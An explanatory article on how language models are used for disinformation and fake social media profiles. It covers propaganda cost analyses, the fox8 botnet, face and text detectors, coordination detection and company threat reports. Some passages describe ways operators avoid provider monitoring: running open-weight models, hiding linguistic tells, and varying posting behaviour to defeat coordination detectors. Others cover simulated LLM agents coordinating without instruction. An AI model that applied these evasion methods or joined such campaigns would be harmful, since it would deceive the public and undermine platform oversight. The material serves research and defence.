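# Language models and the mass production of disinformation and fake online profiles

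## The 2023 warning and the cost of producing propaganda

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Long before that, governments, political parties and hired firms were paying people to write posts, comments and articles under invented names. This is called an influence operation, an organised, deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Writing was a large part of the labour in these operations, and an LLM can do it at almost no cost.

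Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with the intent to deceive. An influence operation often uses disinformation but does not have to, since a fake local resident can post true stories and still deceive readers about who is writing. An invented identity like this is called a persona, and it has a name, a biography and often a photograph. A fake profile is an account that presents a persona. If software controls the account at least partly, it is a social bot, and a group of social bots under one operator is a botnet.

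In October 2023, Augenstein, Baldwin and sixteen colleagues warned in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* that people could exploit LLMs for "generating false but credible-sounding content and profiles at scale". Most were university researchers, including Filippo Menczer at Indiana, Emilio Ferrara at Southern California and Renée DiResta at Stanford. One worked at Meta, which builds LLMs, and three came from fact-checking organisations in Britain, Spain and Italy.

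Much of their paper concerns a different problem, the unintended errors that LLMs make. A chatbot with gaps in its training data may state a falsehood as confidently as a fact, which is usually called hallucination. Better training data, or a system that looks up sources before answering, can reduce such errors, but neither helps against a user who wants a false statement. The two problems also make each other worse, because text from disinformation sites ends up in the training data of later models.

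### Four malicious uses

Augenstein and colleagues described four ways to misuse a model on purpose. In one, the personalised attack, an operator pastes someone's earlier posts or emails into a prompt and asks for a message to match, which might be disinformation, a phishing email or harassment. True statements mixed into the text make it easier to believe.

An operator can also imitate a particular journalist, politician or fact-checker. With enough samples of that person's writing, the operator can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, chosen set of texts) to write in the same style, then circulate forgeries to discredit the person.

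Fact-checkers have limited time, so they mostly check claims that have already spread widely and rarely look at something ten people have seen. Operators can exploit this by using a model to reword one falsehood as many times as they like. If a hundred versions reach ten readers each, the claim reaches a thousand readers, but no single version spreads widely enough to attract a check.

The remaining use is creating fake profiles. Automation lets a few operators run many credible accounts and look like a crowd. This matters because people check a claim less and share it more when many others appear to have liked it.

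In 2023, fake profiles were the only use with a documented case, a network of ChatGPT-driven Twitter accounts called the fox8 botnet. The paper also mentioned fabricated news websites with AI-written text and tens of thousands of followers on social media. It described the other three uses with "can", "could" and "will". *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version on 22 August 2024, as Price (2024) noted on infoDocket. *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models* kept the warning almost unchanged in its abstract, which refers to "convincing, yet false, content and profiles on a large scale".

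Researchers have since demonstrated much of what was conjecture, at least in the laboratory. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that research on misuse grew rapidly after 2023. They list studies in which LLMs rewrote claims to evade detectors, tailored stories to different audiences, simulated personas and generated comments. Most of these studies show what a model can do, which is weaker evidence of misuse than catching an operator doing it.

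### The argument about supply

DiResta had made this case before ChatGPT existed, in a September 2020 essay in The Atlantic, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*. Her main example was "Alice Donovan", a freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence, whose articles several left-leaning American sites published. The agents behind Donovan had too much to write, so they plagiarised other people's work, recycled their own and put stolen photographs on their profiles, which helped investigators unravel the operation. China had solved the same problem with manpower, and by 2016 its paid commenters were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year. DiResta argued that text generators would remove both the labour limit and the telltale repetition, giving even unsophisticated operators an "essentially infinite" supply of disinformation.

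Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues developed the argument in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023, nine months before the eighteen-author warning. DiResta again co-wrote the paper, with researchers from OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used the disinformation researcher Camille François's division of an operation into actors, behaviour and content, and asked how LLMs would change each.

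On actors, they expected lower costs to draw in more propagandists and to favour firms that sell propaganda. On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with one target at a time. On content, they expected fewer of the mistakes that reveal a writer is foreign, and less "copypasta", identical text posted by many accounts, which investigators search for.

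The 2023 paper cited some evidence that language models were already easy to misuse. One researcher had fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from the forum 4chan and put more than 30,000 of its outputs back on the site. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Neither case involved a propagandist, and the paper described its analysis as "inherently speculative". Its authors were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but unsure how operators would use them.

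### What a post costs

Sceptics doubted that language models would save propagandists much money, because propaganda was already cheap and someone would still have to read the model's output before posting it. Musser (2023) addressed this disagreement by calculating the costs in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*.

Suppose a propagandist pays writers an hourly wage *w*, and each writes *L* posts an hour. Then:

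cost of a human-written post = *w* / *L*

Now let a model write and a person review. Reviewing is *a* times faster than writing, so a reviewer gets through *aL* texts an hour and each text costs *w*/(*aL*) to check. Generating it costs *c*. Only a share *p* of the texts is fit to use, perhaps after a light edit, so the propagandist pays for 1/*p* texts to get one good one:

cost of a usable machine-written post = (*c* + *w*/(*aL*)) / *p*

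(Musser writes α for *a* and IC, for inference cost, for *c*.) Rearranging the terms shows that the model is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than 1/*a* + *cL*/*w*. Because *c* is tiny compared with wages, the condition is approximately *p* > 1/*a*, which doesn't depend on the wage. Goldstein and colleagues had reached the same rule in a simpler form: if one output in five is usable, the model saves money once a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

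To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worker earns $10 an hour, writes five posts an hour and reviews posts five times as fast, and *c* is near zero. A human-written post then costs $2.00. If half the model's texts are usable, a machine-written post costs $0.80, which is 60% less. But if writing makes up only 20% of the operation's spending, the total falls by 12%.

| Who writes and who checks | Cost per usable post | Saving on writing | Saving on whole budget, if writing is 20% of it |
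|---|---|---|---|
| Human writes | $2.00 | none | none |
| Model writes, human checks, 20% usable | $2.00 | none | none |
| Model writes, human checks, 50% usable | $0.80 | 60% | 12% |
| Model writes, human checks, 90% usable | $0.44 | 78% | 16% |
| Model writes, nobody checks | under $0.01 | over 99% | about 20% |

The last column can never pass 20%, however good or cheap the model becomes. Musser noted that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. This fits what investigators later found in exposed operations, which were limited more by distribution than by text. Still, there are two reasons to treat the 12% as a low estimate of the benefit. An LLM can also write the biographies and replies that keep a persona going, which reduces other costs. And a propagandist may prefer volume to savings, in which case the old writing budget buys two and a half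 times as many posts, though more posts may not produce more belief.

Musser's inputs came from press reports on Russian operations. Job advertisements and investigations put wages between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and output between 5 and 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of $0.44 a post. The speed-up from reviewing was harder to estimate, so he took a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using code-completion tools, although programming is fairly different from troll work. He then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges.

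On average, the model broke even when 25% of its texts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. At 75% usable, it cut the cost of each post by more than two thirds and saved about $3 million over ten million tweets. That saving is uncertain, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million tweets is a realistic volume for a state, since accounts linked to Serbia and accounts linked to Saudi Arabia each posted about 17 million in the campaigns that Twitter disclosed up to 2021.

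Language model prices have fallen since 2023. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared GPT-4, which cost $120 per million tokens of output in early 2023, with GPT-4.1, a later model with similar benchmark performance at roughly a fifteenth of the price. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) For a 40-token post, the length Musser assumed, the cost fell from about half a cent to about three hundredths of a cent. This barely matters in the illustration above, where it takes less than one cent off the cost of a usable post, because nearly all of that cost is the reviewer's time.

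Quality matters far more, since better output raises *p* and, past some point, lets the operator do without the reviewer. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues described models that lost coherence in long texts, repeated themselves and had no information about events after their training. Musser thought most campaigns would need a human check, except those meant only to flood a topic with noise. By July 2026, *InfoOps Bench*, a safety test covering 17 models from 8 providers, took it as given that current models produce persuasive, ready-to-post text in dozens of languages at marginal cost. Operators were somewhere in the middle of the table in 2023 and can plausibly work near the bottom in 2026.

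### Why open-weight models limit monitoring

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what users ask for and close the accounts of propagandists. Musser added this to his equations as the chance of detection for each text, multiplied by the working time needed to regain access, which he guessed at half an hour to two hours. If human writing is the only alternative and 75% of the model's output is usable, a detection chance of about 4% per text would on average send the propagandist back to human writers.

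Monitoring can add much less to a propagandist's costs when an open-weight model is available, because anyone can download the model and run it privately, where its maker can't see or stop misuse. In the illustration, monitoring could add up to $1.20 to the cost of an $0.80 post before human writers became cheaper. If a free model is slightly worse, with 45% of its texts usable instead of 50%, it produces a usable post for about $0.89. Monitoring can then add only about nine cents before the propagandist switches to the free model, and nothing if the free model is equally good.

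Musser's estimates show the same drop. Ideal monitoring could cost a propagandist from under $1 million to about $3.5 million over ten million tweets if no open model was available, but less than $250,000 if there was an open model 90% as reliable. For another pair of models, whose output was usable 75% and 70% of the time, he estimated $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

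Setting up a private model takes some money and skill, which helps the company keep small customers. In CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser assumed that $600 of fine-tuning would bring an open model up to 85% usable output. The private model became cheaper than an equally good commercial model with a 0.1% chance of detection per text after roughly 130,000 texts. He wrote that operators producing fewer texts may accept monitoring.

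While OpenAI still restricted access to GPT-3, its 2020 model, the security scholar Ben Buchanan told Axios that open versions would probably appear and greatly complicate attempts to restrict the technology. Augenstein and colleagues likewise concluded that if large companies add safety training and watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's text), propagandists can use models without them.

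Open models have improved quickly. Using scores for more than 5,000 of them, Puri found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark result had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including a disinformation botnet on the scale of one from the Brexit referendum, and concluded that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. He acknowledged that nobody had fully proved such small models good enough for the job. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) provides some evidence that they are. In its experiments, small open-weight models running on ordinary hardware kept up political personas with a remarkably stable voice, although this consistency may also help investigators spot them. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined texts from a real AI-driven campaign and traced them most probably to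 Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download.

Still, people do not always choose the option that is cheapest on paper, and Musser doubted that propagandists optimise at all. Analysts had predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, but it did not appear for years, perhaps because the tools were awkward to use. In the spring of 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal messages, evidently without anyone reading them first. Their operators had chosen the convenient product even though OpenAI could monitor their use of it.

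## Fake profiles and bot networks, and how they are detected

The Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 each had a name, a picture, a posting history and some followers, which they needed, along with text, to pass as people. Bot operators were using scripts to produce all of this years before ChatGPT, and language models change some of the steps much more than others.

An operator starts a fake profile by creating an identity. An image generator can produce a face that belongs to nobody, so investigators have no stolen original photo to find, and an LLM can write the biography.

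Early bots posted set phrases or words strung together using simple statistics, so researchers looked for repetition, as *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) recounts. An LLM writes something new each time. The difference is even bigger in replies, because an LLM can read a stranger's post and answer it, while a scripted bot can only react to a keyword with a stock line.

The accounts also follow one another so that none looks isolated, and together they retweet, like or link to whatever the operator is promoting. A short script can do this well, so an LLM adds little unless it also decides whom to follow and when. Language models therefore remove clues from the text of a fake profile but leave many in its behaviour.

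### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023) described the best-documented early case in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request, and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of these accounts by hand, 76% were probably people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

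Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, so Yang and Menczer collected every account that did this, 1,140 in all. The websites looked like news outlets but gave no details of any editors, took all their articles from publications such as Forbes and Vox, and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023. The botnet is called fox8, after one of them.

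The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency content. Many occasionally posted selfies taken from Instagram and other sites. On average, each bot followed about 13 others in the network and was followed by about 13, with little variation. Among real users, a few accounts have many followers and most have few, so such an even pattern suggests that someone set the numbers.

The bots also replied to each other. Yang and Menczer compared them with the 7,972 other accounts from their search, whose owners at least shared an interest in AI. Within the botnet, 0.2% of pairs had a reply between them, against 0.016% in the comparison group. Because each bot had more than a thousand possible partners, 0.2% comes to two or three other bots per account.

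About a quarter of the average bot's tweets were original, and the rest were split about evenly between replies and retweets. The bots clustered around this mix, while human accounts varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspected that one program with fixed probabilities chose each account's next action and that ChatGPT only wrote the text.

They also sorted 1,205 tweets in which the bots gave themselves away. In 81% of them, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12% came from requests it couldn't fulfil, such as browsing Twitter to find a tweet to answer. ChatGPT leaves no such trace when it carries out harmless requests, so the 81% doesn't mean that most of the botnet's output was hateful.

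Fox8 shows that somebody was running an LLM-driven botnet in 2023, but not how common such botnets were. The search could only find operators who had failed to filter out a well-known phrase, and filtering it out is easy. Finding one botnet would suggest that there were about two if half of all operators were that careless, or about a hundred if only one in a hundred was, and nobody knows the real proportion. Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but their data can't show it.

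### Generated faces and stolen pages

To estimate how common fake profiles are, researchers need a random sample of accounts and a way to spot fakes that doesn't depend on the operator's mistakes. They can spot faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator, because GANs put the eyes in the same place in every picture.

In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN-generated faces. Of these, 1,066 retweeted the same set of accounts, including Elon Musk's and Fox News's, for unclear reasons. Another 246 replied to strangers with forged screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scam websites, and 67 posted text from ChatGPT.

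They then measured how far the eyes in a profile picture lie from the usual GAN positions:

distance = (‖*L* − *L*GAN‖ + ‖*R* − *R*GAN‖) / (2√2)

*L* and *R* are the positions of the left and right eye in a picture scaled to one unit wide and one unit high. *L*GAN and *R*GAN are the positions where a GAN puts them. The diagonal of such a picture is √2, so the distance lies between 0, a perfect match, and 1. Pictures without exactly one detectable face get a distance of 1.

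A cut-off of 0.02 caught 99.4% of the fake profiles already collected. Among 254,275 accounts that were active on 1 June 2023, 1,181 fell below it. Most were false alarms, such as real people whose eyes happened to be in the right place, so two of the researchers looked at all 1,181 pictures. They agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces and 113 were at least likely. This gives a prevalence of 0.021% to 0.044%, or roughly 8,500 to 17,900 daily active Twitter accounts. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures with a different method and found a prevalence of 0.052%.

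Both figures are small, but neither is an estimate of all fake profiles, because the eye test misses bots that use stolen selfies or faces from diffusion models, the newer kind of generator behind products like Midjourney. Operators have had little reason to use GANs since those products appeared, so the 2023 percentages can't be used as estimates for 2026.

A fake profile also doesn't necessarily have an audience. The 1,066 retweeting accounts had an average of ten followers each. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, examined 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, typically of log cabins, children or wood carvings. By contrast, the median Page had 81,000 followers in April 2024. One AI-generated picture of a kitchen received 40 million views, making it one of Facebook's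 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

The owners seemed to want money or attention and showed little interest in politics. Some sent visitors to websites full of advertising, and others offered products that didn't exist. Many commenters seemed to believe the pictures were real, and congratulated a child on a painting when neither existed.

The images only partly explain these audiences. Facebook was also showing people more posts from sources they had no connection to, which rose from 8% of feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in late 2023. Some operators had also taken over existing Pages. One belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until it became "Life Nature" in December 2023, and it gained over 300,000 more in about a week. DiResta and Goldstein found several such jumps before the Page had posted anything to explain them, which suggests that some of the followers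 were fake too. The researchers had chosen Pages that relied heavily on AI images, so their figures show how large an audience such Pages can reach, but not how large it usually is.

### Judging an account by its text

Ferrara, who wrote an early overview of social bots with Menczer and others in 2016, surveyed bot detection again in 2023. His survey traces the field from simple rules, such as counting posts per day, to classifiers trained on known bots, and then to neural networks that find their own patterns. He expected methods that depend on an account's text to work less well on text written by ChatGPT. He recommended looking for coordination across accounts and platforms, extending detection beyond English, and using simulated AI users to generate training data.

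Evidence from fox8 soon supported his view. Yang and Menczer ran the bots through Botometer, a widely used tool that scores an account from 0 (human) to 5 (bot) using more than 1,000 features. Botometer, which had been trained on bots that predated ChatGPT, scored almost none of them above 2.5. *BotSim*, which simulated a network of LLM-driven accounts, found more generally that detectors that worked on older collections of bots did worse on its simulated ones.

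Tools that look only for AI text had mixed results on fox8. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's detector scored those tweets very high, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged from 0 to 100. Averaging these scores across each account's tweets helped. The mean was 57.7 for the bots and 48.6 for a set of human accounts, and a cut-off of 52.7 separated the two groups fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and a perfect detector scores 1.

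Yang and Menczer then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short messages caused many of the errors, since "thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60.

This problem is much worse when bots are rare. Suppose that 500 accounts in a million are LLM-driven bots and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of bots and 99% of humans. It catches 495 bots but also flags 9,995 humans, so only about one in 21 flagged accounts is a bot. A platform that suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend real people. Half the accounts in the fox8 test set were bots, so testing on it did not show how much rarity matters.

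OpenAI later withdrew its detector as unreliable. The best recent evidence comes from *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates, Menczer and colleagues, 2026). In line with Ferrara's suggestion, the researchers had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. A model received a description of the user, a discussion to join and sometimes the user's earlier messages, then wrote what that user might have written. The researchers trained new detectors on the resulting set of about 264,000 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

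The reported accuracy is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written message higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detectors | Imitated Reddit and Telegram messages | Single fox8 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Best new detectors, trained on the imitations | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.71 to 0.72 |

The new detectors are clearly better, but they lose much of their advantage on a real botnet they weren't trained on. The fox8 scores may be slightly too low, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT wrote every fox8 tweet, and a detector that correctly labels a human-written one as human is marked wrong. Still, a score of 0.72 on a single post is far too low for a platform to act on.

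Marking AI content when it is made would avoid the guesswork. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. But a mark only helps if it survives and platforms show a label, and paraphrasing weakens watermarks in text. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found no AI label on any of the AI-generated Facebook images in its sample, despite Facebook's policies on such content. It also found that users had no option to report an image as AI-generated.

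### Comparing accounts with one another

Coordination detection avoids the text problem by checking whether several accounts behave too much alike to be independent. An investigator picks a behaviour to compare, such as the links accounts share, the posts they retweet or the times they post, and calculates a similarity score for every pair of accounts. The investigator then connects pairs that score above a threshold, and groups of connected accounts become suspects for a person to examine.

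Here is an invented example with four accounts, each of which shares four links in a day.

| Account | Links shared | Link 1 posted at | Link 2 posted at | Link 3 posted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9:00 | 11:30 | 16:15 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 9:01 | 11:32 | 16:15 |
| Cara | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 9:02 | 11:31 | 16:17 |
| Dan | 1, 7, 8, 9 | 15:40 | – | – |

A common measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of links two accounts have in common by the square root of the product of their total numbers of links. Ana and Ben have four links each, three of them in common, so they score 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. Ana and Cara get the same score, as do Ben and Cara, while Dan scores 0.25 with each of them. A threshold of 0.5 therefore puts Ana, Ben and Cara in a group that excludes Dan.

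Popular links count for less, because thousands of unrelated people may share the same news story. If link 1 is such a story and the investigator drops it, the three accounts still score 0.67 with each other, but Dan's score falls to zero. The three also posted each link they had in common within two minutes of one another, which makes coincidence less likely.

This calculation doesn't use the wording of the posts. Ana, Ben and Cara could each introduce the link with a different sentence, which would defeat a search for identical text, but the accounts have to keep linking to the website as long as the operator wants traffic for it. Yang and Menczer found most of fox8 through these shared links.

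A smarter operator can vary the behaviour as well. Suppose each account shares only one of the campaign's links a day, hours apart from the other accounts, along with three unrelated links. Then no pair scores above 0.25, and the bots look no more alike than Ana and Dan. An LLM agent, a model that chooses and carries out its own actions, could do this for each persona separately, giving each its own interests and hours. This reduces the campaign's reach, since each account now promotes the target a third as often. An investigator can respond by comparing months of activity instead of a day, or by combining several kinds of behaviour.

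Real fans and activists also coordinate, sharing the same links within minutes of each other, so a low similarity threshold flags them along with the bots. Yang and Menczer also noted that researchers define similarity differently from case to case, and that a method that is precise for one campaign often doesn't transfer to another.

### Agents that coordinate themselves

In the fox8 botnet, a person apparently wrote the rules and ChatGPT filled in the text. Ferrara's group has since tested whether agents can work out how to coordinate on their own. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 LLM agents. Ten were operatives instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of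 these simulated users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

The researchers ran each of three versions three times, for 50 rounds per run, without telling the operatives how to coordinate. In the first version, the operatives knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

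| | Goal only | Know teammates | Plan together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives' re-shares that went to other operatives | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of what operatives re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operative post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The operatives boosted one another about as much when they simply knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. They copied posts that had done well and settled on tactics familiar from human campaigns, such as repeating key phrases. Their reach grew only modestly, as ordinary agents re-shared more of their posts but didn't comment more often, and the audience didn't become more diverse.

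The "public" in this experiment was also made of LLMs, so its readiness to adopt a hashtag is weak evidence of how people would behave. The results on coordination are more useful. The operatives re-shared the same posts about three times as much as ordinary agents did, so the method in the example above might well have exposed them. But the operatives had no instructions to hide, and the experiment did not test how well they would have hidden if told to.

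*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if agents do learn to hide. Its 22 authors include Menczer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

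This combination makes coordination harder to detect, because agents with different posting rhythms no longer show the synchrony that older detectors look for. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination and test their detectors against simulated swarms. They expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and riskier for the operator.

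They distinguish between what has already happened and what might. They list as documented the deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets. They also point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the text into the training data of language models. They use the term "conditional claims" for the harms they fear from swarms themselves, such as a faked public consensus or mass harassment that drives critics out of public life. Whether these harms occur depends partly on how platforms rank posts and how much they let operators earn from them.

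Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence of a fully autonomous swarm running an influence operation at scale. They describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct networks of distinct AI personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. Fox8 would reach the second level at most. The researchers think the more immediate risk is mixed operations, in which people provide local knowledge and trusted accounts while models provide volume, translation and persistent personas.

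The lack of a confirmed swarm is only moderately reassuring, because a swarm that worked as described would be hard to recognise. Outside researchers also have less data than they did when they found the fox8 botnet. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned then that finding the next such botnet might become impossible.

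## What exposed influence operations did with language models

Now that outside researchers see less of the platforms, much of the public evidence on how propagandists use LLMs comes from the companies that sell the models. These companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a post on a small news site.

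### How a company finds an operation

A company that runs a language model can see users' prompts, the model's answers and any documents users paste in, but a social media platform can't see any of these. Some operators are fairly easy to spot. In one Russian case from August 2026, the users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

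Investigators then search the internet for the exact text the model produced. A match shows which account posted it, and they can follow that account's links and contacts. In the August case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), promotional posts led to the website of a fake research institute. Other companies also pass on leads. A lead from Meta started the investigation of "No Bell", a Russian operation in Africa and one of four influence cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

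It is often impossible to tell from a single request whether a user is abusing a model. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI placed a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The company also can't track a text once the user copies it out of the chat. It can't see what other models or human writers contributed, who logs in to the accounts that post the text, or whether anyone sent an email the model drafted.

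### The Breakout Scale and the first report

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, to rate how far an operation has spread. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no pick-up. In Category 2 the operation is active on several platforms but doesn't reach real communities, and in Category 3 it does. Category 4 means mainstream media have carried its content. OpenAI has placed one operation in Category 5, because a politician responded to it publicly, and none in Category 6, the most serious level. The scale tracks where content travels but gives little indication of how many people see or believe it.

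OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an operation's impact from 1 to 6, and saw no meaningful gain in their audiences from using its models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Meta had recently reached a similar conclusion about fake activity on its own platforms.

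OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo explained the low ratings in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. He said AI helped operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting the text in front of people in a credible way. He also warned that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

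### Six tweets from one prompt

A Russian operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" provides some of the best evidence for Nimmo's explanation. It supplied text to Rybar, a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some of it appeared under the Rybar name. The main user also generated batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar. Some of the Telegram accounts quoted one another, so two comments from the same batch could look like one channel picking up another's story.

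A ChatGPT user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The six tweets are close to a natural experiment, because they had the same author, model and prompt but were posted from different accounts. The most-seen tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-seen, and differences in wording within one batch are unlikely to explain much of that gap. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

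Still, nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and the operator may have saved the best one for the biggest account. Follower counts also don't fully explain the difference in views. The large account got about one view per four followers and the small one about one per fifteen, perhaps because of timing, inactive followers or X's ranking of posts. Since ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, the comparison can't show whether a human writer would have done better.

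Access to an LLM doesn't give an operation an audience of 600,000 followers. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. Another prompt concerned a plan for election interference, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious of these projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Most of what the user described was distribution, and generating text with an LLM does little to reduce that cost. OpenAI found no sign of the planned activity on the ground and rated Fish Food at the top of Category 3.

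### Fake commenters, false institutes and planted articles

Operators without a large following have tried several other routes to an audience.

| Operation and date of report | Route to readers | Reach that OpenAI found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on US technology, June 2026 | Fake commenters on X | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Iranian comments, October 2026 | Fake commenters | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
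| False Israeli institute, August 2026 | Website, social media posts, Telegram channels | 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Fish Food, February 2026 | Established X and Telegram accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone" in Argentina, February 2026 | Invented local news Pages, articles on news sites | A few hundred followers per Page, some articles in regional outlets | Low 4 |
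| No Bell in Africa, February 2026 | Invented academic writing for news sites | About 3,000 followers for the largest Facebook Page known, articles in several countries | Low 4 |
| Iranian articles, October 2026 | Invented journalists writing for news sites | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian research centre in Latin America, October 2026 | Front organisation, forged messages and audio | Fact-checks, official denials, a politician's response | 5 |

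Johnson (2026) reported the 5 and the 4 from October in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, and Bot Mutiny gave the 2 for the Iranian comments.

OpenAI found that planting stories in established media reached more people than running fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The ratings fit this finding, partly because any operation that gets into mainstream media qualifies for Category 4. But a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina, typically got fewer than ten reactions to its Facebook posts. It was still rated above Fish Food, which had a tweet with over 150,000 views, because of a few articles in regional outlets.

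The fake commenters had the least success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. In one, operators probably working for a private company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In the other, they attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and related accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it depends on data centres and was itself a target. But it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own activity, a result that would not help it blame opposition to data centres on China.

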